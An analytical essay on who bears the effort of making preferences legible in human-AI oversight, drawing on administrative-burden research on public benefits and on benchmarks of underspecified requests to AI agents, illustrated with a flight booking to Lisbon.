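# Who bears the cost of making preferences legible in human-AI oversight

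## What has to be translated in human-AI oversight, and who can pay for it

Human oversight of an AI system consists of telling the system what to do and checking what it did. Both require translation, because people have to put what they want into terms the system can act on, and the system has to report its work in terms people can check. A translation cost is any time, effort, money or computation that anyone spends on this, or any accuracy they give up.

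Suppose a woman wants to fly to Lisbon with her father for a wedding. She uses an agent, an AI system, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as searching for flights, filling in forms and paying. She gives it the city and the date and asks for the cheapest option, but does not mention that her father cannot walk far. The agent asks whether they need a checked bag, and she says yes. It proposes a flight, then a hotel, then a total price, and she approves each. That evening she reads the confirmation carefully and finds a 50-minute connection in Madrid with a change of terminal. When she asks why, the agent replies that this was the cheapest fare for that date with a checked bag.

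Nothing malfunctioned, but more effort on almost any of five separate pieces of translation would have caught the problem. The woman did four of them when she stated a preference, answered a question, judged what the agent proposed and did, and read its justification. The model did the fifth when it produced that justification.

### What each translation involves

Booking systems accept only exact values, so somebody has to supply them. A request to book a trip "within company policy", an example from Mills's *Seeking Value* (2026), leaves open whose policy applies and which restrictions come with it. The woman's request is also underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the system needs to know to serve her. She may have forgotten to mention it, or she may have had no preference to report, since many people decide whether a direct flight is worth another €60 only when they see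 the two fares. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people construct preferences during an interaction and do not just reveal them.

Telling a model more about a user's preferences does not guarantee a better result. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models in 153 simulated planning conversations set in 40 Chinese cities. The models could see a profile of each traveller that included mobility, pace and budget. At every turn they had to write an itinerary, ask for clarification or report that no itinerary would work. They favoured plans that were feasible but exhausting, and far from what the profile called for. The fatigue scores came from other language models playing the traveller, and people checked only a sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

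When an agent asks a clarifying question, it does some of the noticing for the user. In *MAC* (2025), the instructions for an agent list four reasons to ask one: a missing detail, a vague term ("a nice place"), two constraints that conflict, and a guess that needs confirming. The question about the bag falls under missing details. A question about walking would too, but only if a designer or a model had identified walking as a detail that could be missing. Each question also takes the user a little time and delays the booking until she answers.

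During a task, judging mostly takes the form of permission prompts, in which the agent stops and asks a person to allow its next action. Claude Code, a programming agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to its developer, Anthropic. AARP reported that ChatGPT's agent, a consumer product, asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Designers can also build the pause into the software. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes an airline agent that has one function for quoting a change and another for committing it, with instructions to commit only what the customer has explicitly approved. In other cases the pause depends on the user. Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* describes an agent that stopped for a check before paying for a Southwest flight because the writer had asked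 it to.

Designers still have to decide how much one "yes" should cover. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live demonstration in November 2026 in which the traveller approved an exact booking and price. A mismatch between the approval and the transaction would have stopped the payment, and any later purchase needed a new approval. Fortune (2026) reported that Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, envisions an assistant that foresees a cancelled flight and, on a single "yes", rebooks the trip, claims the refund and orders a rental car. This much looser approval would spare the traveller several decisions, but she would also be agreeing to a car she had never looked at.

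People judge outputs long before anyone books anything, too. Developers pay raters to look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. This is a pairwise comparison, the usual raw material for training a model on human feedback. The training rests on a theory of how people choose, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise. It assumes that every option has a hidden score U for the rater, and that the chance of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its score. With two options, A and B, this gives:

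P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

The number β measures how reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0, the rater picks at random. At β = 1, a rater picks A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than B, and about 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that best explain many choices, then adjusts the model to produce outputs that score well.

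A rater's mark doesn't record the reason for it. One rater may prefer an itinerary because it is cheap and another because it spares an old man a long walk, but the training data will be identical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of human values, which is the kind of meaning found in words like "considerate" or "reckless" that both describe and evaluate.

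Justifications take work from both the model and the person. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. For the Lisbon trip, it might run to pages of fares compared and rejected, while the woman saw one sentence, written afterwards because she asked. Producing those pages took computation, and reading them would have taken her longer than booking the flight herself. Training a model to give solutions that a weaker checker can verify can also reduce its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax.

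### Legibility

Something is legible to a party when it comes in a form that party can read and then act on or check, so the same fact can be plain to one party and illegible to another. For example, everyone at the wedding knows about the father's legs, but the booking form has no field for them.

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this use in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments made land and people readable to officials. He restated the argument in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). One of his examples is a small road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road, because each town names it for where it leads. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work for locals but would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route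 77, which is unambiguous but doesn't indicate where the road goes. Scott's larger example is forestry in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials recorded only the forest's yearly yield of timber and firewood, leaving out the fodder, thatch, nuts, medicines and sap that villagers took from it. Foresters then replanted to suit these records, with a single species of a single age in straight rows, and the forest itself lost much of what the records had left out. The new forest gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, until the soil was depleted and growth declined steeply. Scott adds that large companies simplify in the same way, except that their simplifications must also be profitable.

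Staying illegible also has drawbacks. Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. His example was the late Roman countryside, where a great landlord's hired men beat his tenants. Both points apply to the father. A tick-box for "reduced mobility" would not show that he can manage ten minutes on the flat but no stairs, yet without it the airline has no reason to send anyone to meet him.

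### The possible payers

| Who | What they spend | In the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Time, attention, patience | The woman types, answers, approves and checks |
| Paid raters | Working hours | Strangers compared itineraries months earlier |
| Affected people who never use the system | The consequences of what others left out, and the effort of objecting | The father crosses the terminal |
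| Developers and the firms that deploy systems | Wages, engineering, computing bills | A team decided that the agent should ask about bags |
| Models | Computation, delay, lost accuracy | The agent compares fares and writes its explanation |

The table includes models only to show where a cost first appears. When a model reasons for longer, the developer or customer pays for the extra computing, or the user waits longer. If making a model easier to check also makes it less accurate, the people who rely on its answers have to deal with the extra mistakes.

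Affected people are the easiest to overlook because no one asks them to translate anything. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". His example is predictive policing, in which software trained on past arrests guides the police. The communities most affected by the software's errors have the least opportunity to correct it.

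Whoever first thinks of a way to translate often ends up doing the translating. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, describe building an AI assistant for factory technicians. Its camera needed a clear view of the workbench. When the engineers asked technicians to move things aside, the technicians often moved them the wrong way and sometimes blocked the view further. The engineers then marked the camera's field of view on the bench with tape, and far more of the recordings were usable. In the same project, a technician learned that the system relied on phrases meaning "right now" to match his speech to the video. "Is that something I could say on purpose?" he asked, and offered to learn a list. Watkins and colleagues give no figures for the work either approach required, but the engineers had to mark the bench only once, while the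 technician would have had to remember the phrases for as long as he used the system.

### Incidence

Economists use the word "incidence" to describe who ends up bearing a cost, which may not be the party first asked to pay it. Suppose a city charges cafés 20 cents for every paper cup. If the cafés raise the price of a coffee by 20 cents, their customers bear the whole charge, even though the cafés send in the money. If competition limits the increase to 5 cents, the cafés bear the other 15.

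The work of translation shifts between parties in the same way. A customer who had lost €2,025 to a scam on Booking.com called its helpline and reached an AI agent, but could not explain to it what had happened. She told Baker, in *Booking.com replaces customer service staff with AI*, that she "went round and round in circles". One call can't show how most calls go, but it does show how a company can save on wages by using up a customer's time. A third party can also shift the work. Stoltz (2026) reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, so travellers who had delegated the booking have to do it themselves.

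A change to Claude Code shifted some of the burden in the other direction, from users to the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes permission prompts as requiring "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day and putting the burden of review on users. In August 2026 the company began switching the default to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. These checks use extra tokens, the units of text by which developers meter computation, but Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on four of its plans for them. On those plans, the company now pays for checks that used to take users' attention, though it presumably recovers the money from subscriptions in general. Anthropic's documentation indicates that customers on some other accounts may still pay for the checks. It also says that auto mode nudges the agent to continue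 without stopping for clarifying questions, so some of the effort users save on answering may go into checking the agent's work later.

The burden of making things legible also changes what people convey. France once taxed houses by their windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as possible, and Scott writes that the damage to rural health lasted for generations. The method saved the assessors some effort at the peasants' expense, and the count became a worse measure of the house. A customer story published by OpenAI describes a milder case at Booking.com. People using its AI search at first typed only "Myrtle Beach", as they would into a search engine, but later began asking for a quiet beach in September with their dog. They had presumably wanted these things from the start and left out what they thought the software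 couldn't understand.

How does the burden of translation change what people and AI systems communicate to each other? Which designs share that burden more fairly by moving it to someone better able to carry it? Governments imposed such burdens long before software companies did, and researchers who study public benefits have measured how much learning, compliance work and psychological strain people go through to make themselves legible to a government office.

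## What research on public benefits found about administrative burden

A parent who wants public health insurance for her family has to find out that the programme exists, work out whether she qualifies, prove her income and fill in a form, perhaps in front of an official who seems to doubt her. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, sorted these burdens into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what is available, what the office requires and how to apply. Compliance costs are the effort of meeting those requirements, such as filling in forms and giving evidence. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma, frustration or loss of autonomy that the process causes. Herd and Moynihan kept these three categories in a 2025 review for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which Healthcare Economist (2025) summarised.

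Most of the evidence comes from two American programmes: Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes or disabilities, and SNAP, the food assistance once known as food stamps. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues reviewed, about half of the eligible people who were not getting SNAP believed they did not qualify. Among people outside the programme, 40% cited the paperwork and 37% cited the difficulty of finding time around work and family. Of those who probably qualified, 27% said they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on the government or have other shoppers see them pay with food stamps. *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (2025) found that between 9% and 32% of low-wage workers who had dealt with the two programmes reported a burden, depending on the type. The most common burden was trouble learning about eligibility.

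The evidence is strongest for compliance costs and weakest for psychological costs. When researchers sent letters meant to reduce the stigma of a tax credit for low earners, claims did not rise. That may only mean that a letter cannot change how people feel about a programme.

Public-administration scholars had long studied "red tape", meaning rules that take effort to follow but serve no legitimate purpose, and had looked mostly at how it affects an agency's own employees. Moynihan and colleagues focus instead on what citizens go through, and they assume that many burdens exist for good reasons. "Sludge", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's word, means friction that is excessive or unjustified. *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (Martin, Delaney and Doyle, 2022) notes that researchers use the term for companies as well as governments. It therefore covers a phone company that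 makes refunds hard to claim. For AI oversight, "burden" is the more useful word. A permission prompt takes some of the user's attention whether or not it is worthwhile, and calling it sludge would assume that it isn't.

### Burden as a political choice

Moynihan and colleagues also argue that the level of burden, and how it is divided between the state and the citizen, is often a deliberate political choice. A government that wants to shrink a programme can tighten eligibility, which means a public fight. It can also add questions to the form, which newspapers rarely cover and officials can present as a technical fix or a guard against fraud.

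Their case is Medicaid in Wisconsin under three governors. Tommy Thompson, a Republican, wanted health insurance to make it easier to leave welfare for work. His administration opened the BadgerCare programme in 1999, shortened the forms and sent eligibility workers out to clinics and schools. A state law passed in 2000 barred offices from turning applicants away for failing to obtain a document and required staff to verify the facts themselves. Jim Doyle, a Democrat, wanted coverage for "all kids" and removed more of the paperwork. Scott Walker, a Republican who took office in 2011, thought the programme had grown too large and was open to fraud, although the evidence of fraud by applicants was largely anecdotal. His administration asked federal officials for permission to verify every applicant's residence and to demand proof of income from nearly everyone in the household, including boyfriends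 and siblings. The officials refused most of this, but some adults ended up paying a new $60 fee to renew.

Intent is harder to establish than this sequence suggests. Moynihan and colleagues infer it from the match between each governor's stated goals and the changes his administration made. But the steepest fall in enrolment they describe came under Doyle, the governor who wanted the most people covered. Early in his term, legislators worried that public insurance would draw workers away from their employers' plans, so the state required workers to take a form to their employer to verify that they had no affordable insurance at work. The state expected enrolment to fall by 2% to 3%, but within a year it had fallen by 20% among children and 17.6% among parents.

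That form imposed all three costs. Some families did not know about it, some were embarrassed to give it to their employer, and employers had little reason to fill it in. Officials later concluded that very few applicants could get affordable insurance through work, so the form had mostly kept out families who qualified. The state went back to doing the check itself.

Rules that make people report their work can have a similar effect. In 2018, Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report regularly that they were working, or doing something that counted as work, to stay insured. Moynihan told the journalist Thomhave that there was very little evidence that such requirements raise employment, and better evidence that they cut off people who work, and so would qualify, but cannot manage the reporting. He was talking about work requirements in general and gave no figures, so his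 remark is weaker evidence than a study that tracks who lost coverage.

### Whether hassle keeps out the right people

In 1982, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that an "ordeal", a requirement that wastes the applicant's time, can steer help towards the people who need it most. Suppose that a benefit is worth $60 and claiming it takes three hours in a queue. Someone who earns $30 an hour would lose $90 in wages by queuing, so they stay at work, while someone who earns $10 an hour would lose only $30, so they join the queue. This separates the two without the government examining anybody's finances. The hours in the queue are wasted, so the argument works only if the better targeting is worth more than the lost time.

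It also works only if the ordeal weighs more heavily on people who are better off. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, put this condition and its opposite into one model. In simplified form, a person applies when

(1 + ε)B > κΛ + c

with each side measured in what it is worth to her. B is the benefit and ε is her error about its size, so at ε = −0.4 a benefit of $1,500 looks like $900. Λ is the size of the ordeal, κ is how heavily it weighs on people like her, and c is whatever else applying costs her personally. If κ rises with wages, as it does for a queue, the ordeal screens out people with less need. If κ is higher for poor people, perhaps because they find the forms harder, it screens out the people the programme is for. Poor people may also underestimate the benefit by more, in which case they will stay away even when applying would be well worth the trouble.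 Theory can't say which of these holds for a given programme.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, looked at what happened after the US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits, but other officials decide whether an applicant is disabled enough to qualify. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. To judge targeting, they ask whether an applicant's chance of success went up or down:

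(1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

A figure above 1 would mean that the closures had mainly discouraged people who did not qualify. At 0.93, they had mainly discouraged people who did. The raw counts make the same point more vividly. Each postal area lost about 3.3 applications a quarter and 2.6 awards, so nearly four in five of the missing applications would apparently have succeeded, although the percentages imply that only about half of all applications had succeeded before. (Some of the missing awards may belong to people who still applied, but with less help in gathering their medical records.)

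The office closures most discouraged people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings from applying. Crowding at the offices that stayed open explained 54% of the fall in applications, while the longer drive to the next office, about ten extra minutes, explained 4%. Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs of the closures were 5.4 times the benefits under the government's definition of disability. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, however, the benefits exceed the costs.

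Finkelstein and Notowidigdo worked with a non-profit to identify about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not SNAP, and who therefore probably qualified for SNAP too. They randomly divided these people into three equal groups. The first group received a letter and a reminder postcard saying that they were likely to be eligible and giving the state's number to call. The second received nearly the same letter, but with the number of the non-profit, whose staff filled in the application, helped to collect the documents and dealt with follow-up questions. The third received nothing. After nine months, 6% of the group that received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of the group that got only the letter and 18% of the group that was also offered help. Each additional enrolment cost about $20 with the letter alone and about $60 with help.

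The people who enrolled because of the letters had higher incomes and better health than those who had enrolled unprompted, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's prediction that lowering the barrier would let in people with less need. But they were still eligible, and about three-quarters of applications succeeded in all three groups. The 70% of recipients who never called either number appeared needier than those who did, and they would have had to open the letter and call before someone else could do almost all the remaining work for them.

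The two studies can be reconciled because they concern different people. Closing an office hurts applicants who relied on its staff, while a letter reaches people who keep up with their post. Deshpande and Li also cite a field experiment in Indonesia in which some households had to apply in person for a benefit that others received automatically. That requirement did screen out richer households. So ordeals can work as Nichols and Zeckhauser described, but to know whether a particular one does, a government would have to find out who gives up.

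### Moving the work to the state

In February 2008, Wisconsin widened eligibility for its Medicaid programme and renamed it BadgerCare Plus. The state checked the records it already held against the new rules and enrolled everyone who matched. In *Wisconsin's Experience with Medicaid Auto-Enrollment*, DeLeire, Leininger and colleagues (2012) counted 44,264 people who joined this way, 63% of all new members that month. None of them had to learn about the programme, fill in a form or face an official to join.

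The method had two weaknesses. It could reach only people the state already knew about, and almost 98% of those it enrolled had a child or sibling in the programme. It also enrolled people who may not have needed the programme, since more than 40% already had private insurance, compared with about 30% of people who applied in the usual way. Among people whose incomes were high enough that they owed a monthly premium, those enrolled by this method were much more likely to leave than those who had chosen to join. The people who left had to do the work of getting out of a programme they had not applied for.

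Wisconsin also took over smaller tasks by pre-filling renewal forms with details families had already given, checking citizenship against other databases and building a website where people could see whether they were likely to qualify before they applied. Enrolment in BadgerCare grew from about 215,000 in 1999 to 510,000 in 2008, before the automatic enrolment. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that growth came from easier applications. Even Walker's administration, which wanted more checks, let families who were very unlikely to lose eligibility renew without paperwork, to free staff for riskier cases.

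Tax authorities can do the same with information they already have. Herd and Moynihan told Thomhave about a California pilot in which the state sent people a completed tax return to sign if they agreed with it. They estimated that at least 40% of American taxpayers have taxes simple enough for this. Where the state lacks the data, someone can help applicants with the form. Moynihan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such help raised SNAP applications by almost 80% compared with only telling people that they qualified.

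### What people say about burden

Enrolment counts show how many people gave up, but not how much of a burden the process was for those who got through, so researchers usually ask them. Martin and colleagues surveyed 2,243 adults in the UK and found that they spent about an hour a day on administrative tasks, including bills and shopping problems as well as dealings with the state. People in poor health or with money worries felt worse while doing these tasks, especially when the task related to what they were struggling with, such as claiming benefits.

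Other surveys fit the theory less well. A central claim in the field is that burdens fall hardest on vulnerable people. Vogel, Dahlweg and Hattke (2025), in *Do Vulnerable Citizens (Really) Perceive Higher Bureaucracy Costs?*, tested this on more than 10,000 encounters with German authorities and found support only for one psychological cost, the feeling of having been discriminated against. Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen (2025), in *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context*, surveyed about 10,000 people in the US, the UK, Denmark, South Korea and Mexico, and were surprised to find that respondents associated administrative tasks with more positive feelings than negative ones. They also cite a 2024 review in which 82% of the empirical studies used data from the US, Western Europe or Australia, which leaves much unknown about countries such as Kenya or Nigeria.

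Surveys that ask people how burdensome a process was may partly measure whether they got the outcome they wanted. In *Not Just the Rules*, Hansen and Halling (2026) analysed about 4,000 responses to a German survey of real dealings with the authorities. They then ran an experiment with 1,624 people in Denmark, randomly varying what an authority demanded and what it decided. In both studies, people reported less burden when the outcome favoured them. So if an office refused poor applicants more often, a survey would show them bearing a heavier burden even if the paperwork were the same for everyone.

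Surveys of AI users can have the same error. If someone had asked the woman from the Lisbon example how easy the agent was to instruct, she would probably have given it a good score at lunchtime and a bad one that evening, after reading the confirmation, even though her instructions had not changed. Records of how long people spend, how often they rephrase and when they give up avoid this problem, but they reveal little about stress or embarrassment. A study needs both surveys and records, and it should compare people whose tasks turned out equally well.

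### The three costs in AI tools

A few researchers have applied the framework to software. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP and been rejected at least once. Each tried a chatbot the team had built around an official policy manual. Participants liked that it explained a decision letter in plain language and would spare them an hour on hold. Several also found it less embarrassing than talking to a caseworker, and one said "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care".

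The chatbot also created new work. One participant regularly emailed personal details to caseworkers but would not have typed a case number into the chatbot without first phoning to ask if it was safe. Some would have checked its answers with the SNAP office, which would put them back in the telephone queue. Five accepted its answers without checking, which saved them effort that day, but a wrong answer about what to report could later cause someone to lose their benefits. The applicants were also unusually well equipped, since nine of the ten had a degree and the team had recruited them on Reddit. After less than an hour with the chatbot, they were mostly describing what they expected from such a tool.

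At a call centre for a Chinese power company, the staff who took calls also had to rewrite an AI assistant's notes to suit the company. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 staff whose software transcribed calls and filled in the record of each one. The staff no longer had to memorise addresses while a customer talked, and one man whose headset failed kept a call going by reading the transcript. But the software split up phone numbers, struggled with dialects and wrote long summaries where the company wanted its own standard terms. One team leader said that by the time she had trimmed the template, she might have finished sooner by typing the note herself. Nobody timed the work, so the interviews can't show whether the assistant saved labour overall.

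The most detailed evidence concerns ordinary social media controls. Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, watched 15 blind or low-vision people try to report posts, block accounts and change filters on Facebook or X. All used a screen reader, which reads out whatever element of the page is in focus. When a Facebook user chose to report a post, a panel of options opened, but the screen reader did not move to it and announced only "Dim background". Eight of the nine Facebook users ran into this at least once. On X, the screen reader jumped to the "Done" button after a report, so one man closed the page without learning that he could also have muted or blocked the sender.

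People who could not find a control started again from the beginning, which turned a learning cost into a compliance cost. Some then blamed themselves, which added a psychological cost. Only two of the 15 people had used the reporting or blocking tools before. A company that looked at its usage figures might conclude that blind users had little need for these tools.

### Where the comparison with the state fails

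People who give up on a public benefit have fewer alternatives than people who give up on an AI agent. Disability claimants cannot take their claims to another agency. The state can also compel people, and an American who fails to report a change in income may lose her food assistance or face a fraud charge. Someone who finds an AI agent tiresome can usually close it and book the flight herself. Deshpande and Li could treat a fall in awards as a loss because the people who gave up went without the benefit. A fall in the use of an AI tool might mean that people could not make themselves understood or that they found something better, and usage figures alone are not enough to tell which.

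Not everyone can leave, though. The call-centre staff ignored the software's guesses about customers' moods, but they still had to correct its forms. People who have built their social lives on Facebook cannot easily take their friends elsewhere. The father in Madrid had no account to close. And if a benefits office puts a chatbot between applicants and caseworkers, the chatbot is backed by the state's power over those applicants.

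A more basic difference is that a benefits office has reason to doubt what applicants say. They can gain by understating their income, so the office asks for payslips, and much of the compliance cost follows from that. A travel agent, human or artificial, has no comparable reason to doubt a woman who says her father cannot walk far. The agent also isn't rationing a fixed budget among claimants, which was the purpose of Nichols and Zeckhauser's queue. The usual reasons for requiring proof mostly do not apply to everyday requests like hers, although they do apply when someone asks for help with something dangerous or tries to spend another person's money.

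When the agent reports what it did, it makes the claims, and the user moves from the applicant's role to the caseworker's, deciding what evidence to ask for and how much of it to read. Researchers who study administrative burden mostly argue for asking applicants for less. That advice does not carry over to a machine, because it feels no stigma and does not risk missing work, and the user bears the consequences of its errors.

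Machines can also make help cheaper. Wisconsin needed databases, trained staff and federal permission to take work off its applicants, and in Pennsylvania personal help cost about $60 for each extra person enrolled. A language model can read a policy manual, draft an application or ask a follow-up question for very little money, so cost is a weaker reason to leave that work to applicants. Finding the mistakes is still expensive. The call-centre software produced drafts almost for free, but staff spent their time correcting them. Automatic enrolment used records instead of asking people, and it signed up thousands who already had insurance. They could leave the programme afterwards, but a traveller whose AI agent guesses wrong may be left with a ticket she cannot return.

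## The work of telling an AI system what you want, and who finds it hardest

An agent has to guess when its user leaves something out, and users leave things out for different reasons. To say what they want, they have to know what the system can do, put their request into words, notice what those words omit and correct the system when it misunderstands. Finding out what the system can do is a learning cost. Wording, completing and correcting a request are compliance costs, and doing them repeatedly may also have a psychological cost.

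### Knowing what to ask for and finding the words

A benefits form is tedious, but it lists the questions that matter to the office. Most AI systems give the user an empty text box. The woman booking the trip to Lisbon could mention her father's legs, which the airline's form had no room for, but nothing on the screen prompted her to.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) searched chatbot logs for requests that were likely to run into trouble. One person wrote only that they needed to remove a heart, which could have referred to a photo, a web page or surgery. Another asked for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, which Shaikh and colleagues class with requests that needed something the models lacked, such as live information. Many chatbots can now look up team news, but a person who learned from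 an early failure that they couldn't would have to try again to discover the change.

Users don't have to know how to do the work themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, estimates that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. It gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can list exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. She has little to learn about the software because she already knows what a correct result involves.

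People who know a subject also know its vocabulary. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three junior researchers to do their own work for two weeks with a research agent, which searches for sources and writes a report with citations. Whenever an answer fell short, the researchers rewrote the question and ran it again. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 questions and found that 176 of the last versions added information missing from the first. Of those 176 questions, 45% had first lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare.

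A missing technical term is especially hard to supply because someone new to a field may not know it exists. One question that Wen and colleagues later tested was how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When they replaced the name with "a fungus", the agent wrote about other species, and the score for its answer fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

Three researchers are too few to give reliable percentages. Wen and colleagues also looked only at questions that someone had rewritten, so their figures don't show how often a first attempt was good enough.

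### Noticing what was left out

People often notice that they left something out only when the result comes back, if they notice at all. Wen and colleagues took questions from three sets of research tasks, used a language model to remove the same kinds of detail, and gave both versions to three research agents. They scored every answer by how well it served the full question. Removing all the details lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Removing only the preferences lowered scores much less than removing scope or terminology.

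One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, the answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score halved. Across the experiment, however, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reader who checked the references would have found real evidence for the answer, even though it addressed a different question.

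The agents rarely pointed out that information was missing. GPT-5.4 asked the user to clarify in 13% to 18% of its responses to the fully stripped questions, and the two smaller agents did so in 2% or fewer. Some omissions were harmless. One answer about purifying biogas scored higher after Wen and colleagues replaced the chemical names in the question with general words, because the agent covered those chemicals anyway.

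Whether a user can tell that something is missing depends partly on what is missing. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computing tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder or writing a report from an access log. They wrote six incomplete versions of each task, in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do were either vague or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what information it receives). The table gives averages over 20,160 runs.

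| State of the request | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

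An agent that doesn't know the goal usually fails to finish, so its user can see that something went wrong. When the request left out the constraints instead, agents finished as often as they did with the complete request, but every finished run broke a rule. The father's difficulty with walking was this kind of constraint, and the booking that ignored it also looked complete.

This result of zero is partly due to how Huang and colleagues designed their test. They scored agents against rules that the request had left out, and they never answered agents' questions. But real users also judge a result by what they needed, whether or not they typed it.

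When the context was unclear, agents instead used about 60% more tokens than with the complete request, plausibly because they had to search for the right data. Leaving out a file name saved the user a few seconds, but whoever funded the computation paid for the extra tokens.

Even one missing detail can make an AI agent much less likely to complete a task. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave five models tasks that involved choosing and using software tools. With complete instructions, each model solved between 87% and 100% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. With one detail removed, the range fell to between 45% and 61%, and with two removed, to between 35% and 44%. When the agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, they regained between 11 and 32 percentage points with one detail missing and between 27 and 42 with two. Everyday omissions would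 cause smaller drops, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could already do and, for half of the incomplete versions, removed details without which agents had failed every time.

It is less clear whether a vague request is better than one with an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas leaving the detail out might at least let them notice it was missing. Huang and colleagues found instead that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three categories, but their agents got no replies, so noticing a gap did them little good. A user whose agent can ask questions may therefore do better to leave an obvious gap than to fill it with a vague word.

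### Repairing misunderstandings

When an AI system gets a request wrong, the user can correct it directly (a repair), for example by saying that she wanted the code in JavaScript rather than Python, or ask for the same thing in different words (a reformulation). Shaikh and colleagues counted both in logs from two chatbot services, WildChat and Bing Chat, and in a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23% of users' turns with an AI system and about 7% of their turns with a human.

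Some people start again in a new session instead. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions opened with a corrected or reworded version of something the user had asked in the previous half hour. A WildChat user's turn had a 12% chance of being a repair or reformulation at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance straight after another repair or reformulation. One misunderstanding may lead to the next, or some requests may be difficult throughout, but the logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

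The comparison with human assistants is rough. The people in those conversations were crowdworkers, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in ways that make direct comparison difficult. The chatbot logs come from older OpenAI models, and a language model did the labelling, which agreed reasonably well but not perfectly with human labels. The human assistants asked people to clarify in about 2% of their turns, the same as the AI systems, but they asked more follow-up questions. Users asked 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the human assistants and 15.6 times as many as the AI systems.

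In a chat, a correction takes a message or two, but it takes more once the system has done a long piece of work. The woman with the Lisbon booking would have needed a new flight. Wen and colleagues' participants used a research agent that could not take follow-up messages, so for every correction they had to submit a new question and read another full report.

### Experts and beginners

The same task can turn out very differently depending on who asks for it. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 tasks for computer-use agents, which operate a web browser on someone's behalf, and varied only the person making the request. A language model played 44 personas, four in each of 11 fields: an expert, an adult aged 65 or over, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. For each task, the model read the original instruction, rewrote it in the persona's words and answered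 the agent's questions in character. The agent saw only the conversation.

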